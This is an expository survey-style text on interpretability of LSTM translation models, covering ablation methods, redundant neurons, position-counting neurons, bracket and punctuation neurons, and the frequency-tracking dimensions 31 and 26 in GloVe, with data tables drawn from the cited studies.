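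The choice of replacement value also changes which components look important. To get a reference ranking, Li and Janson replaced each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. The ranking from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. The reference method disturbs the model less than zeroing does, but it is imperfect because it can leave some information about the original sentence in place.

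Finding the constant takes extra computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the result stops improving. For a group of neurons, the best constants depend on which other neurons are removed, so in principle a cumulative test would have to refit them each time it removes more neurons.

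Dalvi's group took the practice of clamping neurons to zero from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). That paper compared clamping to zero with clamping to the mean in image networks, and found that zero did significantly less damage. This may be because units in many image networks commonly output zero when a filter has found nothing. An LSTM neuron's output ranges between −1 and 1, and zero has no such special role there.

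Two papers test more than one replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model and repeats its main tests with the mean. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its neuron removals in a 32-billion-parameter model using zero, the mean and the value from a contrasting input.

The choice of replacement value matters more when more of the model is removed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested a circuit, a small set of components that its method identified as responsible for a prediction. When the study removed the circuit, zero, mean and resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When it kept only the circuit and replaced everything else, the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. On that evidence, the choice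 of zero should matter less in the early part of Bau's curves, where 450 of 500 neurons remain, than in the later part, where few are left.

Replacing a neuron's value with another value it often takes can still create a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose two neurons both track position and always move together, from −0.9 at the start of a sentence to 0.9 at the end. If a researcher replaces one neuron's value on the last word with its value from some first word, the pair becomes (−0.9, 0.9), a combination the model never normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that enough swaps of single entries will always produce such states, unless the normal states fill a box aligned with the axes.

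Some of these departures are harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a neuron is positive or negative, moving it from 0.9 to 0.2 has no effect on the output. Other departures activate parts of the network that normal inputs never reach, and the resulting behaviour can wrongly seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Neither LSTM study tried a replacement other than zero, so this kind of spoofing may account for some unknown part of the 15 to 20 lost BLEU points.

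### Neurons that cover for each other

Spoofing makes neurons look too important, while redundancy makes them look less important than they are. Suppose two neurons hold the same information and the decoder can use either. Removing one leaves the BLEU score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 10 points. Testing one neuron at a time gives each an importance score of zero. A cumulative test attributes none of the drop to the neuron removed first and all 10 points to the second.

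One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which is a neuron's average contribution over every order in which the neurons could be removed. It gives each of the two neurons 5 points. Computing the exact value requires far too many removals, so *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes work that scores neurons by an estimate instead.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a strong case of redundancy in GPT-2-small on the same naming task. Three attention heads play a large part in producing the right name. Before the model turns its scores into probabilities, the right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

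Methods that examine components one at a time can't distinguish a useless component from a backup that is completely inactive in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore remove the three main heads first, then rank every other head by how much the effect of removing it has grown. For a randomly chosen pair of a known backup and another head, this ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing.

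The LSTM studies remove neurons cumulatively, which partly protects the test against redundancy. Near-copies within a model receive similar MaxCorr scores, so removing neurons in ranked order soon removes all of them, and a copy near the top can't mask the effect of removing another for long. In Bau's experiment, the encoder has also finished before any neuron is removed, so only the decoder can compensate, by using information that the remaining neurons already hold.

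This objection applies more to the results from the bottom of the ranking. Removing the bottom 50 neurons lowers performance by 2 or 3 points while the other 450 remain. Those 50 may still hold useful information that the model also stores elsewhere, perhaps spread over many neurons.

Testing every group of neurons would identify the most important one, but there are about $2 \times 10^{69}$ ways to choose 50 neurons from 500. Sajjad and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. They list shortcuts, including removing neurons one at a time, extending only the most promising groups at each step, training a model to predict which parts can be removed, and clustering similar neurons before removing them. All of these can miss the most important group.

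### Without the neuron, or without ever having had it

Every removal described so far leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This tests whether a trained model relies on a neuron, but another model might be able to learn the same task without it. To find out, researchers have to retrain the rest of the model after removing the neuron.

Dalvi and colleagues did both with a classifier that predicts parts of speech from the neurons of an English translation encoder. With all the neurons, it was right for 93.5% of words. They then kept only a tenth of the neurons, chosen by the classifier's own weights:

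| Neurons kept | Same classifier, the rest set to zero | Classifier retrained on the kept neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The bottom tenth of neurons seems almost worthless without retraining, but a classifier retrained on it comes within nine points of the accuracy of the top tenth. Those neurons held most of the information, but the original classifier had learned to use other neurons for it. Similarly, Jiwei Li's group found that accuracy held up after they removed GloVe's two dominant dimensions and retrained the networks.

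The two LSTM studies did not repeat this with the translation models themselves. Their BLEU results show that an already trained decoder depends heavily on the top 50 neurons, but a decoder trained without those neurons might have used the others to recover much of the lost performance.

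## Why do neurons that track word position rank so high?

For one English–Spanish model, Bau and colleagues list the top ten neurons under each of their rankings, with the percentage of each neuron's variance explained by position and by word identity. Each entry below gives the neuron's number, then those two percentages in that order. SVCCA ranks directions rather than individual neurons, so its entries have no neuron numbers.

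| Rank | MaxCorr | MinCorr | LinReg | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 464: 92 / 10 | 342: 88 / 7.9 | 464: 92 / 10 | 86 / 26 |
| 2 | 342: 88 / 7.9 | 464: 92 / 10 | 260: 0.71 / 94 | 1.6 / 90 |
| 3 | 260: 0.71 / 94 | 260: 0.71 / 94 | 139: 0.86 / 93 | 7.5 / 85 |
| 4 | 49: 11 / 6.1 | 383: 67 / 6.5 | 494: 3.5 / 96 | 20 / 79 |
| 5 | 124: 77 / 48 | 250: 63 / 6.8 | 342: 88 / 7.9 | 1.1 / 89 |
| 6 | 394: 0.38 / 22 | 124: 77 / 47 | 228: 0.38 / 96 | 10 / 76 |
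| 7 | 228: 0.38 / 96 | 485: 64 / 10 | 317: 1.5 / 83 | 30 / 57 |
| 8 | 133: 0.14 / 87 | 480: 70 / 12 | 367: 0.44 / 89 | 24 / 55 |
| 9 | 221: 1 / 30 | 154: 63 / 15 | 106: 0.25 / 92 | 23 / 60 |
| 10 | 90: 0.49 / 28 | 139: 0.86 / 93 | 383: 67 / 6.5 | 18 / 63 |

A neuron or direction that tracks position comes first in all four lists, but the lists differ a lot below that. Position explains more than half the variance for three of MaxCorr's ten neurons, eight of MinCorr's, three of LinReg's and one of SVCCA's directions. So MinCorr's is the only list that position "dominated", to use the 2021 survey's word. Word identity explains most of the variance for seven of LinReg's entries and nine of SVCCA's.

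MaxCorr's list is the most mixed, with three position neurons, three identity neurons and four for which neither property explains even a third of the variance. One of those four, neuron 221, follows the boundaries of noun phrases.

The MaxCorr, MinCorr and LinReg lists together contain eight different position neurons, out of 500 neurons in the model, and all eight are in the MinCorr list. The table covers only one of the 18 models. The paper says that many top neurons capture position, but it gives no counts for the other 17.

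Bau and colleagues attribute the difference to how the information is stored. Position is simple enough to fit in a few neurons, while word identity is often spread over many because a word carries several kinds of linguistic information.

The choice of models probably also helped position neurons rank high in the MinCorr list. Unlike tense, word order matters for copying a sentence and for translating it into any of the five languages. Position could therefore top the list even if each translation model depended on it less than on tense. Correlation may also favour smooth, simple signals because of how it is defined, regardless of how the model uses them.

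### A neuron that runs from start to end

Explained variance doesn't show how a position neuron's activation changes over the sentence. Position could explain more than 90% of the variance both in a neuron whose activation rises steadily and in one that responds only to the first word.

Dalvi and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a word is at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence. Neuron 1903 ranked first by the probe's weights. In one example sentence of about 30 words and punctuation marks, its activation rises from strongly negative through zero to strongly positive.

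A network that reads only from left to right could not produce this pattern in sentences of every length, because at the tenth word it does not know whether the sentence will end at the twelfth or the fiftieth. But this encoder reads in both directions and has two layers. In the usual design the second layer receives both readings, so it can combine a count from the start with a count from the end. In a sentence of $n$ words, word $t$ is number $t$ from the start and number $n+1-t$ from the end, and the difference is

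$$t - (n+1-t) = 2t - n - 1$$

This is negative in the first half, zero in the middle and positive in the second half, whatever the sentence's length. Neuron 1903 may compute something similar, but one sentence isn't enough to tell, because a plain count that happens to cross zero near the fifteenth word would look the same.

The same study found that the probe and the cross-model ranking identified the same top position neurons. Only the probe uses position labels, so their agreement is good evidence that these neurons track position. It doesn't show that translation depends on them, because neither method measures what the decoder uses. The paper doesn't report how many neurons the two methods had in common or how accurate the position probe was.

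A single neuron can also combine position with other properties. Bau and colleagues found a neuron whose activation is strongly negative on numbers at the start of a sentence, such as the "31" that opens a numbered paragraph in a UN resolution. It responds much less to numbers later in the sentence, or to other words at the start. They suggest that it detects the start of list items. Planning a probe for this combination would be hard without first seeing the neuron.

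### Earlier networks that tracked length

In a network that reads from left to right, the length of the text so far is the same as the current word's position, so the "length" units in earlier papers behave like position neurons.

In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (2016), Xing Shi, Kevin Knight and Deniz Yuret found that a group of units that track length enables a translation network to produce output of a suitable length. Unlike the later networks, theirs had no attention. Its encoder had to compress the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed size, a bottleneck that *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) had introduced attention to remove. The decoder had to get the sentence's length from that vector, whereas a decoder with attention can also look back at every source word to tell whether it has covered the sentence.

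Dalvi and colleagues treat the high rank of position neurons as a sign that their ranking works, because the 2016 paper had found that position matters in translation. But their models use attention, so the earlier result doesn't show that position matters as much in them.

Next-word language models track length too. In *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) trained LSTMs with 64 units on text in many languages. They correlated input length with every entry of the memory cell, hidden state and three gates, and charted the best correlation in each component for 13 languages. Some memory entries were sensitive to input length, as Karpathy's group had found with line length in a character-level model. No hidden-state or gate entry correlated strongly with input length.

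That seems to conflict with neuron 464, a hidden-state neuron for which position explains 92% of the variance. Part of the difference may come from the choice of measure. Suppose a memory entry grows by 1 at every word and the output gate stays at 1. Over a 20-word sentence, the entry's correlation with word position is exactly 1. The hidden value is 0.76 at the first word, 0.96 at the second and almost 1 from the third onwards, so its correlation with position is only about 0.44. Position still explains 100% of the hidden value's variance, because the value at each position is the same in every sentence.

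The models were also trained for different tasks. A translation decoder with attention reads the encoder's hidden states but not its memory cell, so it can use position only if the encoder puts it into the hidden state. A language model can keep a count in its memory cell and use the output gate to keep that count out of the hidden state.

Qian and colleagues also trained an LSTM to judge the sentiment of film reviews. This model makes a single prediction, after the last word, and doesn't generate text, but some of its memory entries still tracked length. The researchers had expected this because every sequence has a length. A length counter can therefore develop in a task with no obvious need for one, so finding this neuron in many models is weaker evidence that the task requires it.

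### How an LSTM counts

Counting is easy for an LSTM because its memory is updated by addition. If the forget gate stays at $f$ and every word adds the same amount $u$, a memory entry that starts at zero has the value

$$c_t = f\,c_{t-1} + u = u\,\frac{1-f^t}{1-f}$$

after $t$ words, or simply $ut$ when $f$ is exactly 1. Any lower value makes the count leak. With $u = 0.1$, as in the earlier word counter:

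| Forget gate | After 5 words | After 20 words | After 50 words | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 | none |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 3.95 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.995 | 1 |

With the gate at 0.9, the count has almost stopped increasing by the twentieth word. The sigmoid function that produces the gate's value approaches 1 but never reaches it, so an accurate counter needs an input large enough to bring the gate very close to 1, which is called saturating the gate.

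*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes how saturated gates turn a memory entry into a general counter. When the input and forget gates are both at 1, a candidate of 1 or −1 raises or lowers the count by 1. Closing only the input gate keeps the count unchanged, and closing both gates resets it to zero. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, cannot count this way because its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so the count can never leave that range. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) restates this difference.

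To see whether networks learn such counters in training, Weiss and colleagues trained networks of ten units to recognize strings in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM stayed accurate up to 256, and one entry in its memory visibly counted up and then down. Beyond 256, it began to accept strings with one b too many. The GRU already made this mistake with strings of more than 38 a's, well within its training range.

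The LSTM failed because its gates were not fully saturated. The researchers give the example of a counter that rises by 0.99 for each "a" and falls by 0.98 for each "b", which would be off by a full step after about 100 pairs.

*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) used a harder task in which the count goes up and down many times. The networks read brackets one at a time and predicted which could come next, which requires keeping count of the brackets still open. They were trained on sequences of up to 50 brackets and tested on sequences of 52 to 100. An LSTM with three units got every long sequence right in nine of ten runs, and 99.98% of them in the tenth. The median was 84% for GRUs and 7% for simple recurrent networks. In further experiments, an LSTM with a single unit also learned the task.

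They then mixed six kinds of brackets, each of which had to balance separately. In one LSTM with eight units, six tracked the depths of the six kinds. Some of the trained networks also had units that counted the length of the input. The task doesn't require the length, since the brackets that can come next depend only on which ones are open, so these counters, like the one in the sentiment model, have no apparent use. Suzgun and colleagues compare them with the units in the translation studies.

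### Where the count becomes unreliable

Training doesn't reliably produce a counter that works at every length. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the bracket task with single-unit LSTMs. All ten networks were almost perfect on sequences of up to 100 brackets but failed on every sequence of 1,000, making their first mistake after about 917 brackets on average. Longer training didn't solve the problem, and the researchers rarely saw saturated gates. On a sequence of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most of the LSTMs failed shortly before the end, as they would if their memory leaked and returned to zero too early.

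Sentences are rarely long enough for small leaks to matter. In a translation model, a more immediate limit is the tanh applied to the count before it reaches the hidden state. In the counter that adds 0.1 per word, the hidden value rises by 0.098 between the first and second words, but by only 0.006 between the twentieth and twenty-first. A bracket counter avoids this problem because its critical test is whether the count is zero, where tanh is steepest. Weiss and colleagues point out that tanh makes comparing two counters unreliable, and a decoder would have similar difficulty telling word 40 from word 41.

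A slower counter better separates later words. If it adds 0.02 per word, its hidden value rises by 0.017 between the twentieth and twenty-first words, almost three times as much as the faster counter's. Between the first and second words it rises by only 0.020, about a fifth as much as the faster counter's. Several counters with different speeds or starting points would therefore help a model locate words throughout a long sentence. This could be one reason why the English–Spanish model has at least eight position neurons for such a simple quantity.

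The extra counters may also be there simply because the network has room for them. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) found that several units counted together in LSTMs that had more units than their task required. Bau and colleagues report only the percentages, but plotting the eight neurons' activations against position would help to distinguish these explanations. Similar curves would suggest copies, while curves that are steep in different parts of the sentence would suggest a division of labour.

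### What could a translation model use position for?

A translation model may use word position to decide when to stop. The 2016 work by Shi, Knight and Yuret is the most direct evidence for this, though it comes from a network without attention. However, *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) found two reasons why translation systems give a high probability to an empty translation. One is label smoothing, a training technique that makes a model less confident in its answers, including translations of the correct length. The other is that every sentence ends with the same very common end marker. A model can evidently hold information about length and still give an empty translation a high probability.

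*Controlling the Output Length of Neural Machine Translation* (Lakew, Di Gangi and Federico, 2019) added length information to a Transformer's position signal and obtained shorter translations. This shows that length information can influence a model's output when engineers supply it, but not what an LSTM does with a counter it has learned on its own.

Position could also guide attention. English and Spanish often put words in a similar order, so when a decoder is producing its seventh word, the most useful source word is often near the seventh. Position also helps distinguish repeated words, such as three occurrences of "the" in one sentence. The standard attention mechanism works from the encoder's hidden states and gets no separate information about word position, so those states have to contain it. If this explanation is right, position neurons would matter most for language pairs with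 similar word order. Bau and colleagues had suitable models for testing this, since their five target languages include Arabic and Chinese as well as French and Spanish, but they did not report the comparison.

A third possibility is that position helps the model follow conventions at the edges of a sentence, such as capital letters, final full stops and numbered paragraphs. The list-item neuron fits this idea, although nobody has tested how the decoder uses it.

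Neither of the two LSTM ranking studies removed only the position neurons. Bau and colleagues changed the values of individual neurons to alter the tense, number and gender of translated words, and the same procedure would work for position. An experimenter could set neuron 464 to the values it would have if every word stood five places later, then check whether the translation stops early or attention moves to the wrong words. Another test would replace the eight position neurons with their average values and compare the damage with that from doing the same to eight identity neurons. The translations should have the wrong length or word order if the decoder depends on position, but should change little if the position neurons are a by-product of how LSTMs work.

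## What do punctuation neurons respond to?

Some of the earliest examples of punctuation neurons come from language models that read text one character at a time. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues trained such LSTMs on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured each character by the value of a single memory entry. One entry turned on inside quotation marks. Others turned on inside code comments or strings, or inside the parentheses after an "if", and one grew stronger as the indentation deepened. The line-length counter mentioned earlier came from the same search.

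The term "punctuation neuron" covers at least three behaviours. The table shows how three idealized neurons would respond to a short numbered paragraph:

| | 12 | . | The | committee | ( | Geneva | ) | agreed | ; |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to any mark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays on inside brackets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marks the sentence end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

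A neuron can respond to a punctuation mark using only the current input, but it needs memory to stay active inside brackets, because a word like "Geneva" is the same input inside brackets and outside them. Marking the end of a sentence also takes context, because here the full stop follows a list number and the sentence ends with a semicolon, as some paragraphs of UN resolutions do.

### Holding a value between two marks

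An LSTM can track brackets with one memory entry, using its gates much as the counters described earlier do. It sets the entry to 1 at "(", holds it there through ordinary characters and resets it to 0 at ")". It needs only the current character to set the gates correctly.

Straight quotation marks are harder, because the same character opens and closes a quotation. The entry has to switch to the opposite of its previous value, so the candidate must depend on the previous hidden state. One solution is to overwrite the entry at each quotation mark with

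$$c_t = g_t = \tanh(3 - 10\,h_{t-1})$$

The hidden value starts at 0, so the first mark sets the entry to almost 1. With the output gate open, the hidden value becomes 0.76, so the second mark sets the entry to almost −1. The third sets it back to almost 1.

Karpathy and colleagues note that it is easy to write weights by hand that track quotations. They wanted to know whether ordinary training on real text would produce such weights. Their training procedure could not directly detect dependencies longer than 100 characters, yet the quotation entry held its value through a passage of about 230. They suggest that it developed on shorter quotations and then generalized. After 230 characters, a forget gate at 0.99 would leave only 10% of the original value and one at 0.999 would leave 79%, so either the gate was very close to 1 or the network refreshed the value along the way.

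They also tested how well the whole network remembered open braces in the Linux code by comparing it with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the previous 20. They measured the average probability each model gave to a closing brace when one came next. When the opening brace was at most 20 characters back, the LSTM did only slightly better. Its advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The network evidently kept track of open braces, though less well over long distances. The researchers did not remove the readable memory entries, so the test doesn't show whether the network relied on them to track braces.

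A network may also use many entries for the same purpose. *LSTMVis* (2016), which introduced a tool for viewing hidden states, trained an LSTM on an artificial language of brackets and digits. The brackets nested up to four deep, and each digit had to match the current depth. The network's states changed mainly at brackets, and several seemed to track the fourth level. More than one entry followed depth, which is unsurprising because depth is almost the only thing to predict in that language.

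### Brackets in fifteen translation models

Bau and colleagues measured bracket tracking in their 15 translation models. For each neuron, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the neuron's values with bell curves, and used it to predict whether a word was inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision $p$, the share of flagged words that really are inside, with recall $r$, the share of inside words that the neuron flags:

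$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

Suppose 100 words of a text are inside brackets and a neuron flags 120 words, 66 of them correctly. Precision is 0.55, recall is 0.66 and F1 is 0.60. F1 also depends on how common the property is. Flagging every word would give an F1 of 0.10 if one word in twenty were inside brackets, and 0.33 if one in five were.

The table gives the F1 of the best and second-best neurons in each model, followed by the best neuron's rank out of 500 under three cross-model measures:

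| Target language and model | Best F1 | Second F1 | MaxCorr rank | MinCorr rank | LinReg rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish 1 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 14 | 44 | 26 |
| Spanish 2 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 8 | 43 | 21 |
| Spanish 3 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 11 | 34 | 23 |
| French 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 37 | 41 | 14 |
| French 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 28 | 44 | 60 |
| French 3 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 140 | 122 | 68 |
| Arabic 1 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 119 | 195 | 228 |
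| Arabic 2 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 4 | 117 | 67 |
| Arabic 3 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 17 | 92 | 49 |
| Russian 1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 10 | 47 | 44 |
| Russian 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 10 | 72 | 31 |
| Russian 3 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 25 | 67 | 114 |
| Chinese 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 5 | 85 | 63 |
| Chinese 2 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 5 | 47 | 37 |
| Chinese 3 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 5 | 59 | 47 |

(The ranks seem to count from zero. The neuron from the first Spanish model has a MaxCorr rank of 14 here but comes 15th in the paper's list of top neurons.)

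In 13 of the models, one neuron is clearly better than all the others at detecting words inside brackets, and MaxCorr ranks it in the top 40. The exceptions are French 3 and Arabic 1, where the best neuron is only 0.02 ahead of the second and ranks below 100th. These two models may spread the information over several neurons, so that no single neuron has a close counterpart in other models.

That would also help explain why MinCorr ranks bracket neurons lower than MaxCorr does, with a median rank of 59 compared with 11. MinCorr scores each neuron by its worst match among the other models, so two models without a clear bracket neuron can lower the scores of bracket neurons in the others. Position neurons would not be affected in this way if every model has one.

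Even the better bracket neurons make many errors, with an F1 of 0.6. The researchers did not test how the decoder uses these neurons. It could use their signal to keep the right words between the brackets in the translation, or to close the brackets.

### Marks, and words that do similar work

Word identity explains only 31% of the variance of neuron 232, the bracket neuron in the first Spanish model, but 93% for neuron 139 and 96% for neuron 494, which Bau and colleagues label "punctuation/conjunctions". A neuron that responds to the mark itself has nearly the same value every time that mark occurs, whereas a bracket neuron has different values for the same word in different places. The 31% probably comes from the brackets themselves and from words that often appear inside them, such as the years after resolution numbers.

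The neurons that respond to punctuation marks are also matched more consistently across models. Neurons 139 and 494 rank third and fourth by LinReg and tenth and twelfth by MinCorr, while neuron 232 is outside the top 20 on both lists. SVCCA likewise finds two directions in its top 20 that respond fairly clearly to punctuation marks, but only a noisy one for being inside brackets, which also responds to dates and prepositions.

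Neurons 139 and 494 both respond to more than punctuation. Neuron 494 responds to commas and semicolons, and also to "also" and "well". "Well" is probably there because of "as well as", which joins items in a list much as a comma does. Another neuron, ranked 13th by LinReg, responds to an opening parenthesis and to "namely", "i.e.", "see" and "or", which can all introduce an explanation. These neurons may respond more to what a mark does in the sentence than to which character it is.

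Dalvi and colleagues found a similar mixture in their models. Apart from the position neurons, some of the top neurons in their cross-model ranking corresponded to relations (a label that includes prepositions), conjunctions, determiners and punctuation. They don't give a count for each group, so only a few of these neurons may correspond to punctuation.

Their probe also needed fewer than ten neurons to identify the tag for a full stop. The probe could have done this by recognizing the mark itself, so the result doesn't show that the model had a neuron for the end of a sentence. UN documents would allow a direct test, because a neuron for full stops should respond to the one after a list number, as in "31 .", while a neuron for sentence ends should not respond there but should respond to a semicolon that ends a sentence. Neither LSTM ranking study reports this comparison.

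### Boundaries without marks

Character-level models have units that respond to another kind of boundary, the end of a word. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained an LSTM with 256 units on seven million characters of Wikipedia. For each unit, they listed the five places in the training text where its activation was strongest, positive or negative. They recognized a pattern in about 40 units.

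One unit seemed to respond to closing punctuation. All five of its peaks are at a full stop or a closing parenthesis, but all five also directly follow a year, as in "in 1921.", so the unit may respond to the end of a date instead. A list of peaks cannot settle this because it leaves out the unit's response to all the other full stops.

Another unit peaked at the ends of words and of shorter words inside them, such as "it" in "its" and "according" in "accordingly". Kementchedjhieva and Lopez think it more likely that the unit signals the end of a familiar string of letters than that it predicts the next space, since its correlation with the probability the model gave to a space was only 0.08. They considered themselves lucky to have found it and warned that other models might not have such a unit.

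Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, then looked for such units in LSTMs that had never seen a space. They removed the spaces from Wikipedia text in English, German and Italian, leaving the punctuation in place. In each trained model, they correlated every unit with a variable that was 1 at the last letter of a word and 0 elsewhere. They then used the best unit to detect word ends with a single threshold, and compared it with a classifier that used the whole hidden layer:

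| Language | Correlation of best unit | F1, best unit | F1, whole layer | Accuracy on new words, best unit | Accuracy on new words, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 0.877 | 0.930 | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| German | 0.69 | 0.866 | 0.919 | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Italian | 0.57 | 0.856 | 0.922 | 75.5% | 82.9% |

The accuracy figures come from tests on words that the classifier had not been trained on. Word ends made up half the positions, so guessing would score 50%. In German, the single unit scored slightly higher than the whole layer.

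Hahn and Baroni originally looked only for correlations above 0.70 and missed all three units until a reviewer encouraged them to look further. They also tested simple recurrent networks, which have no gates. Whole-layer F1 was still 0.85 to 0.92, but the best single unit reached only 0.66 to 0.71. These networks held much of the same information, with less of it in any single unit, so how localized a property is depends partly on the type of network.

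The German unit's errors suggest it tracks common chunks of text more than words as such. It often missed the boundary in "bis zu" ("up to"), which works almost like one word. It also put false boundaries after "haupt" ("main") in compounds such as "Hauptstadt" ("capital"), and after "sie" ("she") in "sieben" ("seven"). These models had no spaces to predict, so their boundary units presumably help predict which letters can come next.

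### How many neurons does a word class need?

Dalvi and colleagues used a probe to estimate how widely their translation models spread information about each word class across neurons. The probe, which they trained with a penalty on large weights, gives each class a weight for every neuron. For each class, they sorted the neurons from largest to smallest absolute weight and counted how many it took to reach 25% of the total.

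For example, suppose the absolute weights for a class add up to 40, so a quarter is 10. The count is two if the two largest weights are 5 each, and 40 if the 40 largest are 0.25 each.

This rule produced the counts given earlier, from a couple of neurons for month names to several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Full stops, German postpositions and the group that includes "when" and "where" each had fewer than ten. The neurons left out of a count still hold three quarters of the weight, so a count of two for month names doesn't mean that two neurons are enough to recognize every month. The counts also depend on the cut-off and on the scale of each neuron, since a neuron whose value changes little needs a large weight to affect the prediction.

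Some neurons respond most strongly to a specific kind of word. Of the ten words that most activate neuron 1925 in the English–French model, nine are months and the tenth is "presidential". The top ten for neuron 1590 are all two-digit numbers. Neuron 1960 responds to "no", "not", "nor" and "none", but also to "whether" and "appeal".

In an English–Arabic model, Bau and colleagues found one neuron that responds to months and another that responds to years, both in MaxCorr's top 30. The year neuron also responds to "7439th" and "10.15", which contain four digits. The model could have learned this four-digit pattern from spelling.

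The list-item neuron described earlier responds when a word is a number and opens the sentence. An LSTM could compute this in a single neuron because it multiplies the input gate by the candidate. If the gate opens only at the first word and the candidate is large only for numbers, their product is large only when a number comes first. The gate can detect the first word because the previous hidden state is still at its starting value, normally zero. It is unknown whether the actual neuron works this way.

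### Why small classes might fit in a few neurons

Neither LSTM ranking study tested why some word classes need so few neurons, so the explanations here are conjecture. These classes may need fewer neurons because they contain fewer words. A neuron that responds to months has to separate only twelve words from the rest of the vocabulary, while a neuron for nouns would have to recognize thousands.

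Another possible explanation is that the members of a small class tend to have the same function. Months mostly appear in dates, and a translation model can treat them almost alike. It needs more information about a noun, including its number and sometimes the gender of its translation. The first Spanish model has separate neurons for these, including one that detects plural nouns with an F1 of 0.87. A probe for nouns might therefore spread its weight over many neurons that each encode part of the information.

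A researcher could compare these explanations by training the same probe on twelve randomly chosen nouns. If identifying those nouns also required only a couple of neurons, the small size of the class would be enough to explain the result for months. If it required dozens, the similar use of month names would be the better explanation.

Frequency may also help. Commas, full stops and conjunctions occur in most sentences, so a model has many chances to learn them, and mistakes on them often affect BLEU and perplexity. But frequency is probably not the whole explanation, because postpositions are rare in German and still took fewer than ten neurons.

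## Why do two GloVe dimensions track word frequency, and are they needed?

In their 2016 erasure experiment, Jiwei Li and colleagues tested GloVe's 50 dimensions on eight tasks. Three of the tasks, labelling parts of speech, types of name and phrase boundaries, also use the vectors of neighbouring words. The other five use only the word's own vector to predict its prefix, suffix, sentiment, shape (the number of characters) or frequency. In seven of the tasks, the network chooses between labels, from three for sentiment to 250 for prefixes. For frequency, it predicts the logarithm of how often the word occurs in Wikipedia.

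Each task had its own network, with two hidden layers of 50 units. With GloVe vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it, trained new networks and repeated the test, dimension 26 dominated instead. Importance spread over most of the other dimensions only after they removed both and trained again. No word2vec dimension dominated in this way, though some mattered more than others. Related tasks shared a few of these, such as dimension 34 for parts of speech and phrase boundaries.

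### What the two dimensions contain

Results on the frequency task suggested what the two dimensions track. When the researchers trained the networks with dropout (explained below), dimensions 31 and 26 lost most of their influence on most tasks but still stood out in predicting frequency. The researchers then compared each dimension's size with word frequency and found an $R^2$ (the squared correlation) of 0.55 for dimension 31 and 0.27 for dimension 26, which correspond to correlations of about 0.74 and 0.52.

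A linear relationship with frequency leaves nearly half of the variance in dimension 31 unexplained, and almost three quarters in dimension 26. Part of this may be due to a mismatch in the word counts. The vectors were trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword, a large collection of news text, but the frequency task used counts from Wikipedia alone. If the researchers used the same counts for the correlations, words that are common in news but rare in Wikipedia would weaken them.

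The 50-number vectors for "king" and "unk" show the scale of these numbers. GloVe Explorer's *Explainer* lists the vector for "king", and a forum question reposted as *What is “unk” in the pretrained GloVe vector files (e.g. glove.6B.50d.txt)?* (2019) lists the one for "unk". The question doesn't include a count for "unk", but it is presumably much rarer than "king" in news and encyclopedia text.

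| Word | Entry 31 | Entry 26 | Share of the vector's squared length in these two entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.993 | −2.223 | 31% |
| unk | −1.219 | 1.086 | 21% |

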